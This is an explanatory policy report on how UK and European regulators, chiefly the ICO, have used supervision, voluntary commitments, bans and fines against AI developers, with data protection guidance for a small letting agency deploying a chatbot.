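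The campaign for an inquiry began with a data breach at the Ministry of Defence, which in 2022 leaked details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. The ICO decided not to investigate formally. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned John Edwards about the case on 21 October 2025 (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

A month later 73 signatories wrote to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, about a "collapse in enforcement activity" and asked for an inquiry into the ICO. They were 18 organisations, including Big Brother Watch, Foxglove and the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, and 55 individuals, including Erdos and several other professors of law. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not sign. The ICO had already fined Capita £14 million, which weakens the claim of a "collapse", but the signatories were relying on the annual report for 2024/25.

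Onwurah replied on 26 November, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Open Rights Group* (2025). Two days earlier, the committee had begun work on data security across government, which overlaps with the ICO's performance but is not an inquiry into it.

The second request came on 8 July 2026. In Open Rights Group's *Data security inquiry and eVisa* (2026), 20 groups and experts, mostly concerned with migration, complained that the ICO had not acted on errors in the Home Office's digital immigration records. They repeated the request for an inquiry, which suggests the committee had not opened one by then. Open Rights Group was the only signatory of both letters, and neither concerned AI developers.

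The ICO defended its decision on the Afghan breach by saying that the case involved a court injunction and highly classified information, and that the ministry had assured it that steps had been taken to prevent a repeat. The ICO has since reached a written agreement with the government on raising data protection standards. This may well improve practice in Whitehall, but it does not address the signatories' complaint that the ICO accepts assurances where it could make orders.

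Ministers have left scrutiny of the ICO to Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2026) records that Ian Murray, asked about slow complaint handling, answered on 21 April 2026 that the ICO was independent and accountable to Parliament, and that select committees could question the Commissioner. That leaves MPs to decide whether to hold the inquiry. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026) records that Onwurah raised the ICO's leadership crisis with the science secretary on 15 July. The regulator has since moved to a different government department, so a different committee may decide on the inquiry.

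## What investigations, fines and other voluntary pledges have achieved

Supporters and critics of the ICO's approach disagree about whether companies keep voluntary promises, whether formal action changes their conduct more, and how long each method takes. There is little evidence on these questions because European regulators have taken few formal actions against AI developers, under laws that differ in scope and procedure.

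Regulators chose companies to investigate and companies to supervise for different reasons. Italy acted against OpenAI after a data breach, and the ICO investigated xAI after reports of sexualised images. But the ICO chose companies for supervision based on risk, market share and training data. If investigated companies behave worse than supervised ones, that may only be because regulators investigate companies that were already behaving badly.

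### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to assess whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments. The White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and researching risks to society. Of the ten developers in the ICO's October announcement, only DeepSeek did not sign the White House commitments.

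The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company scored one point for an indicator if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

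The average score was 53%. These are the scores of the nine companies that also appear in the ICO's announcement:

| Developer | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

These nine average 60%, slightly higher than the full group. Apple scored very poorly, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

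The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports are consistent only with the lower figure. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, at 92%, partly because those that made no such models received full marks.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies had published, so the 53% is not the share of promises they kept. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and a company might guard its weights well but say nothing about it for good security reasons. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

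The study also has no baseline from before the companies signed. The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a company may have scored highly by promising what it was already doing. The ICO's ten developers may also have made commitments that matched their existing practices.

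Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, tailored to the company and publicly verifiable. The ICO's commitments do fairly well on the first two points, at least for Anthropic and Apple, whose changes concern named documents. They also overlap with existing legal duties, and a regulator with formal powers is checking progress. They do badly on public verification. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly on their progress six months after making a commitment, which would be April 2027 for the ICO's ten.

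Promises to pause an activity have a better record. LinkedIn kept its suspension of training on UK members' data in place for more than 13 months. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. By the time Meta resumed, it had improved its notices and objection process, removed identifying details from data and added output filters, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary by a privacy specialist.

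Meta's UK pause lasted only three months and brought smaller changes. The Irish regulator seems to have obtained more from the same company by waiting longer, without needing an order. However, complaints across Europe and an opinion it requested from the European Data Protection Board helped. A pause is also easier to check than a training filter, because the company has to tell its users before it starts again.

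The newest pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, is much broader. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published the principles on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the foundation ran confidential discussions afterwards. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence in developing the most advanced systems, human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

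The foundation says it does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles create no law and carry no penalties, although people could later cite them against the companies, as Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out. They are too new for anyone to judge their effect. Even in two years, a researcher using Wang and colleagues' method would struggle to decide whether a company had been prudent.

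### Do formal measures change conduct more?

The Italian case against OpenAI contains two quite different measures, an emergency ban and a fine, and only the ban clearly changed the product.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It cited the breach, the lack of age checks, and doubts about transparency and the lawful basis for training. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do, and on 28 April it announced that the service was back, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

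Within those weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age verification system. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary argues that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. That is plausible for the speed of the changes, since each day of delay kept OpenAI out of a national market. The commentary goes too far in suggesting that European investigations helped push OpenAI to establish itself in Europe, because OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

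The Garante decided on 2 November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million, and announced the fine on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first fine for generative AI under the EU's privacy law. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis, and had not been transparent with users. It also ordered a six-month public awareness campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites.

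In April 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered OpenAI to run an information campaign by 15 May. According to the Garante, OpenAI never carried it out properly.

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds, which became public on 28 May. Under the EU's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in Europe deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that establishment is. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish company on 15 February 2024. The court held that the Garante should have handed over its unfinished case then, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*.

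The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. It considered only the first of the company's ten grounds of appeal. OpenAI had provided a guarantee for the €15 million while the case was pending, which the court declared void. The second awareness campaign never ran, because the court had suspended it in 2025. The Garante could still have appealed after March, but Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows no appeal.

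The ban, which lasted about a month, produced all the changes that OpenAI is known to have made, and the fine added none. Critics of the ICO can fairly cite the ban as evidence for formal powers, while its supporters can fairly reply that the fine shows a penalty may achieve nothing. The ICO would not face the same jurisdictional problem, because the UK left the one-stop shop with Brexit.

DeepSeek offers a rare comparison between regulators. Italy's regulator, the Garante, blocked its chatbot in January 2025, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum commentary. In the UK, DeepSeek kept operating and made or promised changes under the ICO's supervision, but nobody outside the ICO can yet identify them. The Italian ban protected new users, but neither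 regulator's approach removed anyone's data from models that DeepSeek had already trained.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission got a firmer result from X, Elon Musk's social media platform. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. This was the first time a lead regulator in the EU had used such powers over AI. X agreed within days to suspend the processing. The proceedings ended on 4 September, when X made its undertaking permanent.

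X paid no fine, and the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's wider use of public posts to train Grok. But X gave its undertaking to a court, which can punish a breach, and none of the ten developers in the UK has accepted a comparable risk.

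The ICO's own largest test of its powers over scraped data has gone less well. Clearview AI collected more than 20 billion photographs of faces from the web so that its customers, mainly police forces, could identify strangers. The ICO and its Australian counterpart opened a joint investigation in July 2020. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview £7,552,800, down from the £17 million it had provisionally announced, and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held.

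Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and national security bodies. The ICO then appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which largely sided with it in October 2025. The Upper Tribunal held that UK data protection law did apply and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal. By then, more than five years after the investigation began, no tribunal had decided whether Clearview broke the law.

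An appeal normally suspends an enforcement notice, so the deletion order had little practical force during the appeal. Clearview had stopped serving British customers before the fine. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands also fined it at least €20 million each, and it kept selling its service to American police.

Clearview is unusual, though, because it has no British business to protect and few reasons to please a British regulator. Google, Microsoft or Amazon could hardly argue that UK law does not apply to them, and could not ignore an order affecting their UK customers. The case shows that a fine has little effect on a company that has already left the UK, but it is much weaker evidence of how the ten developers would respond to one.

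### The Grok investigations

In early 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children from ordinary photographs, and some of the pictures were circulating on X. On 7 January the ICO said it had requested urgent information from X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X in the UK and Europe, and X.AI LLC, which develops Grok.

On 3 February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into both companies. According to its statement that day, the investigations mainly concern whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built enough safeguards into Grok's design and deployment to stop people making harmful images of others. William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, said the reports raised "deeply troubling questions", particularly where children were involved.

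The ICO planned to gather evidence from the companies and examine their lawful bases, design choices and safeguards. It had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach. If it finds enough, it must consider the companies' response before making a final decision. It said it would not comment further while the investigation continued. On 8 October 2026 it confirmed the investigation was still under way, and by early December there was no sign of a published finding.

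Two other regulators also opened investigations. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, had opened one into X on 12 January. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in *X marks the spot* that Ofcom cannot directly investigate xAI as the developer, because the Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. Data protection law does cover xAI, so the ICO was better placed than Ofcom to examine how Grok was built. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced on 17 February 2026 that it had opened a third inquiry, into X's duties to people in the EU.

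The ICO paused its supervision of xAI once the investigation had begun. Neither Stan nor Privacy Laws & Business explains why the ICO could not do both at once. The likely reasons are that a company facing a fine will have lawyers check every answer, and that informal assurances from the ICO's supervisors could complicate a later case against the company.

For now, the pause leaves the company whose conduct worried the ICO most as the only one of the eleven that has made no commitments under the programme. The formal investigation may still reach the same questions about training data, because it covers Grok's development as well as its images.

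#### When the ICO escalates

The ICO escalated the xAI case less than four weeks after its first public statement, because of a new and very visible harm. Nothing in the ICO's statements suggests that xAI had refused to answer the supervisors or had broken a commitment to them.

The Grok reports also fit the ICO's October warning, quoted by Poireault, that it would intervene over avoidable harm or inadequate safeguards. The ICO's action against Snap and its large fine against Reddit also centred on children. Judging by these few cases, the ICO turns to formal powers when harm is serious and public, especially when it affects children.

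Harm from training data is rarely as visible as the harm in the Grok case. Ruth's post about her son's epilepsy would give a newspaper much less to report than a faked picture of a child. A developer that broke one of its October commitments could therefore conclude that the Grok case doesn't apply to it. The ICO could correct that impression by investigating a broken commitment, but it has not yet had to show whether it would.

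#### What has changed at X and xAI

Ofcom's investigation of X has produced one confirmed improvement. Ofcom found that accounts that had not been age-verified could, in certain circumstances, still access age-restricted pornography on X. X fixed the problem immediately when Ofcom raised it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The flaw was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

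Ofcom then stopped investigating compliance with the duties that protect children from harmful content, without making any finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It used formal powers to get the information but secured the change by raising a concern and accepting the company's fix. The ICO's case against Snap ended in much the same way.

The evidence on Grok itself is less encouraging. On 12 June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the Grok platform despite earlier pledges to improve. This does not prove that xAI's later safeguards failed, because the platform may have been hosting old images rather than making new ones. But it offers little evidence that voluntary pledges worked, or that investigations did, since three regulators had had cases open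 for about four months or more.

Some of the people affected took legal action without waiting for the ICO. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, said in early June that she was suing xAI for invasion of privacy over fake pictures of her in a bikini (ABC News, *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company*, 2026). By late July she was asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). If the ICO finds a breach, it could order such changes itself with an enforcement notice.

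### How long does each take?

| Case | Opened | Ended or latest stage | Fine | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO and Clearview AI | July 2020 | Sent back to the First-tier Tribunal, October 2025 | £7.55 million, contested | Had left the UK market before the fine |
| Italy and OpenAI | 30 March 2023 | Annulled 18 March 2026 | €15 million, annulled | Privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks, in spring 2023 |
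| Ireland and X, over training posts | August 2024 | Ended 4 September 2024 | None | Permanently stopped training Grok on about three months of EU users' posts |
| Ofcom and X | 12 January 2026 | Open on 14 October 2026 | None so far | Closed a gap in its age checks |
| ICO, X and xAI | 3 February 2026 | Open on 8 October 2026 | None so far | No change attributed to the ICO |

Formal action can be very quick or very slow. The Irish court case was over in a month, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of the Italian ban. In both cases the regulator tried to stop ongoing conduct, and the company had to decide at once what to give up to continue. The fines came after long investigations into past conduct, and the companies had strong reasons to appeal.

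Informal requests varied similarly in how quickly they produced results. Meta and LinkedIn stopped training within days when regulators raised concerns. The ICO's supervision programme, which mostly sought better documents and safeguards, took perhaps 16 months to produce its October results. That is about half as long as Italy took to impose a fine and lose it in court, but far longer than either of the two urgent measures took. A company can stop a practice within hours, whether a court orders it to or a regulator asks informally, but redesigning the practice takes months.

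The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ICO mark an enforcement notice as urgent and demand compliance after as little as 24 hours, though the company can challenge the urgency in court. This power weakens the argument that the ICO must choose supervision because enforcement is slow. An urgent notice would be useful against a developer about to train on a sensitive dataset, but would do little about a finished model.

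Large fines remain uncertain, even for wealthy companies. Days before the OpenAI ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine that the country's regulator had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The judges largely accepted that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. PPC Land reports a claim by the campaign group noyb that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large companies. Noyb is a persistent critic of the Irish regulator, and much of the unpaid money is under appeal in cases the regulator may win. Still, these companies can reasonably treat a fine as a distant and negotiable cost.

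If the ICO's Grok investigation moves as fast as its investigation of Snap, it will end around January 2027. If it takes as long as the Clearview case, a fine would come in December 2027, before any appeal.

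## What the report means for smaller organisations that deploy AI

A business that wants a chatbot in early 2027 can't wait for the Grok investigation to end. It has to decide using the information that developers and suppliers provide, which now includes the October commitments. A developer's commitment to the ICO does not discharge any of the deployer's own data protection duties, even after the ICO has questioned that developer for over a year.

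The commitments mainly concern how developers train their models. A deployer's duties concern the processing of what its own customers type into the finished product, which is separate and has a different purpose. The ICO has not declared any of the ten developers compliant, so a deployer has no such finding to rely on. The UK GDPR also requires a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees", and the controller has to check those guarantees for itself.

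Heaton, who advises small firms, said after the October announcement that responsibility for an AI tool that handles personal data lies mostly with the business using it, not the company that built it. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities*, a page on AI agents, calls data protection compliance a minimum threshold for both developers and deployers. The two statements are compatible if each company is responsible for its own processing, but someone then has to determine which processing belongs to which company.

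### Who is responsible for which processing

Suppose a letting agency with 40 staff buys a website chatbot from a software company (the supplier), which runs it on a model from one of the ten developers. The chatbot answers questions about vacant flats, books viewings and takes repair requests. Ruth, whose old forum post about her son's epilepsy ended up in a training set in the earlier example, rents a flat through the agency. She tells the chatbot that the light on the stairs is flickering and that this worries her because her son has epilepsy.

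The model has now received the same fact about the same boy twice, and different companies are responsible each time.

| Processing | Likely controller | Likely processors |
|---|---|---|
| Copying Ruth's forum post and training the model on it | Developer | Any cloud company that only stores the data |
| Answering Ruth's message about the light | Agency | Supplier, and the developer if the model runs on its service |
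| Using her message to improve the supplier's own product | Supplier | Depends on the supplier |
| Using her message to train the developer's next model | Developer | Depends on the developer |

If the agency lets the supplier or developer reuse Ruth's message, it discloses her data to another controller and needs a lawful basis to do so. Ruth was reporting a faulty light and is unlikely to expect her message to train a commercial model. The simplest option for the agency is to refuse. Developers' standard business terms generally rule out training on a customer's data unless the customer agrees, whereas consumer chatbots often allow it unless the user switches it off. An employee who pastes a tenant's email into a personal chatbot account may therefore expose more data than the official chatbot does.

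The answer also depends on where the model runs, which the agency can't tell from the model's name alone. If the supplier sends each tenant's messages to the developer's own service, the developer is a processor (strictly a sub-processor, because the supplier brought it in). If the supplier has downloaded an open model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and runs it on servers it controls, the developer receives nothing. The difference is largest for DeepSeek. Its own service stores data in China, so the agency would have to comply with the rules on international transfers, but a supplier could run a downloaded DeepSeek model entirely in Britain.

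Heaton's rule works well for most of this but is too simple for some products. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response*, the ICO pointed out in December 2024 that a developer's overarching decisions can affect how a model operates once somebody else deploys it. The developer chose the training data and decided what the model will refuse to do, and a letting agency can't change either. In some arrangements the two could be joint controllers. That seems unlikely for a chatbot that takes repair requests, because the agency decides why to collect the messages and what to do with them. It would be much harder to decide if the agency bought a ready-made tenant-screening product whose criteria the supplier had chosen.

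### The agency's own duties

The agency needs a lawful basis for reading and keeping Ruth's message, and legitimate interests will normally do. Contract is a less secure basis, because her tenancy agreement is probably with the landlord. The agency can pass the three-part test for legitimate interests far more easily than a developer that scrapes the web, because Ruth came to its website, knows whom she is writing to and wants it to use her message to get the light repaired. The agency must still decide how long it needs to keep a record of the chat, and should not keep it indefinitely just because the software does.

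Because her message mentions her son's epilepsy, the agency also needs an Article 9 condition, even though it never asked about his health. Explicit consent is probably the most practical condition, and the agency, unlike a scraper, can ask for it. The agency can reduce the problem by asking people to leave out medical details the repair does not require, and by letting them speak to staff instead of the chatbot.

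The agency collects the data directly from Ruth, so it must inform her at the time and can't rely on the exception for disproportionate effort that helps developers. A short message beside the chat window, linked to the full privacy notice, could cover the essentials:

> This chat uses AI. Our supplier and the company that runs its AI model process your messages so that we can reply. They do not use your messages for training. We delete chats after six months.

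The full notice would name the companies, or at least describe them, and add the lawful basis, any transfer abroad and Ruth's rights. The agency can write this in ten minutes, but making sure it is true takes longer, because the agency has to read both the supplier's and the developer's terms before it can promise that nobody trains on the chats.

The agency should do a data protection impact assessment before launching the chatbot, because it receives remarks about health and may have access to tenants' records. The ICO's general guidance on AI treats most uses of AI with personal data as likely to be high risk, though a chatbot that only gave out opening hours would hardly need an assessment. A few pages should be enough if they cover how this chatbot could harm these tenants.

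The most serious risk probably comes from the agency's own records rather than the model's training data. Chatbots of this kind usually work by retrieval, in which software searches the agency's files for relevant records and passes them to the model with the question. If the chatbot tells Ruth that her neighbour is two months behind with the rent, the information almost certainly came from the agency's database, and no developer's promise about training data would have prevented the disclosure. The agency can test for this in an afternoon by having staff log in as one tenant and try to extract another's details.

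The agency's duties grow if its chatbot makes decisions. Many agents expect a tenant's annual income to be at least 30 times the monthly rent. A chatbot that automatically rejected applicants below that level would probably be making a "significant decision" about them without meaningful human involvement. GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the rules on such decisions more permissive but added safeguards. The agency would have to tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and have a person review it if they asked. It would be safer for the chatbot to collect the figures and a member of staff to decide.

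Ruth can also use the chatbot to exercise her rights. She can ask for a copy of her data in any form, so a request typed into the chat window counts, and the agency normally has a month to respond. A data protection complaint made there also counts, and since June 2026 the agency has had to acknowledge such complaints within 30 days. If the chatbot replies without alerting staff, the agency will miss both deadlines.

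#### The contract

The agency must have a written contract that allows the supplier to use tenants' data only on the agency's instructions. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the data secure, help with requests and breaches, delete or return all the data when the service ends, and give the agency the information it needs to check compliance. The supplier needs the agency's permission to bring in other processors, must impose equivalent terms on them, and remains liable to the agency for their failures. If the agency has given general permission, the supplier must announce any change of processor in advance so that the agency can object. Switching from one developer's model to another's will often be such a change.

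A 40-person firm will rarely be able to negotiate any of this. It will have to accept the supplier's standard terms or find another supplier. The law makes no allowance for weak bargaining power, so if the terms let the supplier do as it likes with the chats, the firm's real option is not to buy.

The contract matters even more if personal data is processed unlawfully. Ruth can claim compensation from the agency for all the damage caused by unlawful processing it was involved in, unless the agency proves that it was in no way responsible. The agency can then recover the supplier's share, as far as the contract and the supplier's finances allow. Some developers offer business customers protection against copyright claims, but this may not cover data protection claims.

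### If the developer trained the model unlawfully

If the ICO or a court later finds that the developer broke the law when it trained the model, using the chatbot does not automatically make the agency responsible for that breach. No UK court appears to have decided how far one company's unlawful training of a model affects another company's use of it.

In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said that whether a developer's breach affects later use of a model depends partly on whether the finished model contains personal data. If the model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. If it does contain personal data, an organisation that deploys it should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer built it lawfully, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. The board expects more thorough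 checks where the deployment puts people at greater risk.

On that approach, a letting agency would have to ask reasonable questions, keep the answers and notice if a regulator ruled against the model's developer. It would not have to investigate how a company the size of Google assembled its training data. An agency that downloaded the model's weights and ran it on its own computers would be in a weaker position, because it might be storing other people's personal data.

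A clean answer is out of reach in any case, because the Article 9 problem with sensitive training data remains unsolved. The agency can't honestly write in its assessment that the developer trained the model lawfully. It could write something like this:

> The developer is one of ten that made or promised changes after ICO scrutiny in 2026. We have read its published policies and our supplier's answers, dated January 2027. We know of no finding against it over this model. We will review this if we learn of one.

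An interruption in service is probably a bigger danger to the agency than a fine. If the ICO ordered a developer to stop using a model, every chatbot that depended on that model could fail at once. Italy's 2023 order kept ChatGPT out of the country for about a month. If tenants can only report a gas leak through a chatbot, the agency has a safety problem as well as a legal one, so it should keep its phone line.

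### What to ask the supplier, and what stays hidden

The agency can put most of its questions in one email before it signs:

- Which model does the chatbot use, who runs it, and in which country?
- Who keeps the chats, for how long, and does anybody use them to train or improve a product?
- Which other companies receive the data, and how much notice will we get before that changes?
- How do you stop one tenant from seeing another's records, and what did your last test find?
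- Can we delete one person's chats, and take all of them with us if we leave?
- What did you check about the developer's training data, and can you send us the documents?
- What happens to our service if a regulator restricts the model?

A supplier that cannot answer the first two questions has not examined its own product closely enough. The last two are harder, so a vague answer is less concerning.

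Published documents can fill some of the gaps, though only a few exist because of the ICO's work.

| Document | What the agency can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's updated privacy policy for non-users | Why Anthropic uses personal data at each stage of developing a model | Concerns training, not the agency's chats |
| Apple's fuller privacy documentation | Purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters | Promised without a published date, and few website chatbots use Apple's models |
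| Developer's data processing terms for businesses | Whether it trains on customers' data, and how long it keeps it | The developer writes the terms and can change them |
| Summary of training content under the EU's AI Act | Kinds of source and the most heavily scraped websites | Too general to show whether one person's data is included |
| Safety report published with a new model | What the developer tested before release | Often contains little about personal data |
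| ICO's October expectations | Topics to raise with a supplier | Written for developers |

The agency can safely treat a developer's place among the ten as only a small point in the developer's favour. The eight companies whose changes remain undisclosed include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are among the most likely to be behind a small firm's chatbot. The agency can't find out what these companies promised, whether they have done it, or which Article 9 condition they rely on for sensitive training data. It can't see their legitimate interests assessments. It also can't find out whether Ruth's forum post is in the training set or how often the model repeats private details under attack, and the supplier probably doesn't know either.

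### How far larger firms rely on their suppliers' word

Banks and insurers run into the same limits even though they have compliance departments, judging by *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, published this survey, the fourth in a series, on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version.

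*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they obtained from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. It also reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. If the same firms answered both questions, most relied on assurance and contracts without deep knowledge of the systems, and at least a few relied on them despite having it.

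This reliance is growing where mistakes would do the most harm. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024, and 39% of all systems, up from 33%. Asked about difficulties with governance, 54% of respondents cited applying their usual model risk management principles to suppliers' models. About a third named limited transparency as a major constraint on buying third-party AI.

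The Bank and the FCA warned against direct comparisons with earlier years because the survey's respondents and scope had changed. The survey also covered financial firms, so it doesn't measure what letting agencies know. But a letting agency is unlikely to know more than those firms, because it has no model risk team and much less influence over its suppliers. However, a repairs chatbot is easier to get right than a credit model.

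These figures support the ICO's decision to question developers directly. If most banks can't see inside the models they buy, leaving the checks to thousands of smaller customers would be futile. Financial regulators have reached a similar conclusion about some technology providers. The Treasury designated companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups as critical third parties, and the regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026, Wraight reports. That oversight covers resilience, such as whether the services stay available, and financial firms remain responsible for their own checks. Data protection law has no equivalent designation, so the ICO's informal supervision is the nearest substitute.

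The same figures also suggest that many firms rely on assurances they don't test. Of the financial firms that completed the full survey, 94% had company-wide policies, principles or standards on AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. A letting agency could test for leakage by spending an afternoon trying to extract a neighbour's rent arrears from its chatbot.

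### What the ICO has promised deployers

The ICO plans several publications that would help, and the table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Publication | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency resource for procurement | Help small businesses and public bodies check off-the-shelf AI tools before buying | Planned for 2026/27, with no sign of publication |
| Guidance on AI agents | Explain how developers and deployers of agents can comply with the UK GDPR | Planned for 2026/27; call for evidence closed on 20 November |
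| Guidance on automated decision-making | Explain the rules that changed in February 2026 | Consultation held; final version forthcoming |
| Statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making | Set out good practice that courts must take into account where relevant | Required by regulations, but not in force |

The procurement resource would suit the letting agency best. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* describes it as support for due diligence on "off the shelf" cloud-based AI tools, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized enterprises and public bodies. If it were a standard questionnaire, a supplier could complete it once for all its customers, and a small buyer would no longer need to know what to ask. The ICO could make the resource more useful by adding what it learned from the ten developers, but it has not announced any plan to do so. Without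 that information, many of the answers the agency received would still be incomplete, even if its questions were better.

The guidance on agents may become relevant to firms that never set out to buy one. In *ICO Tech Futures report*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, Leiu cites a forecast by the research company Gartner that around 40% of business applications would include AI agents by 2026, up from under 5% in 2023. A letting agency could easily acquire an AI agent through an update to software it already uses. The program that records a tenant's repair request might then also choose an electrician and send him the tenant's phone number.

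The ICO's definition of an agent is broad enough to include such a program. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* quotes the definition, which covers software that carries out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and automation". The agency would need to decide which records the agent may open, what it may send without approval, and who checks its work. In the Bank and FCA survey of financial firms, 80% of those that answered the detailed questions had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy.

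Businesses that want advice before the guidance appears can also try the innovation hub of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the ICO, the FCA, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. The forum opened the hub in October 2025 and chose agents as its first topic, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. The hub seems better suited to companies that build new products than to a letting agency buying a finished one.

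Regulations made in 2026 require the ICO to produce the statutory code, but it is running late. Slaughter and May had expected it during 2026, and GDPRLocal had expected final guidance that summer. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* still carried an article on what to expect from the code.

Ward, in her note for Burges Salmon, saw the consultation on automated decision-making as an early indication of what the code will require. Deployers can read the consultation draft now, which would be especially useful if their chatbot will accept or reject people.

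Ministers must also lay the final code before both Houses of Parliament. Either House has 40 days to reject it, and it takes effect 21 days after the ICO issues it. Even if ministers lay it in early December, the code could hardly be in force before February 2027. An agency that buys its chatbot in January will have to write its impact assessment under the existing guidance, and should plan to revisit the assessment when the code arrives.
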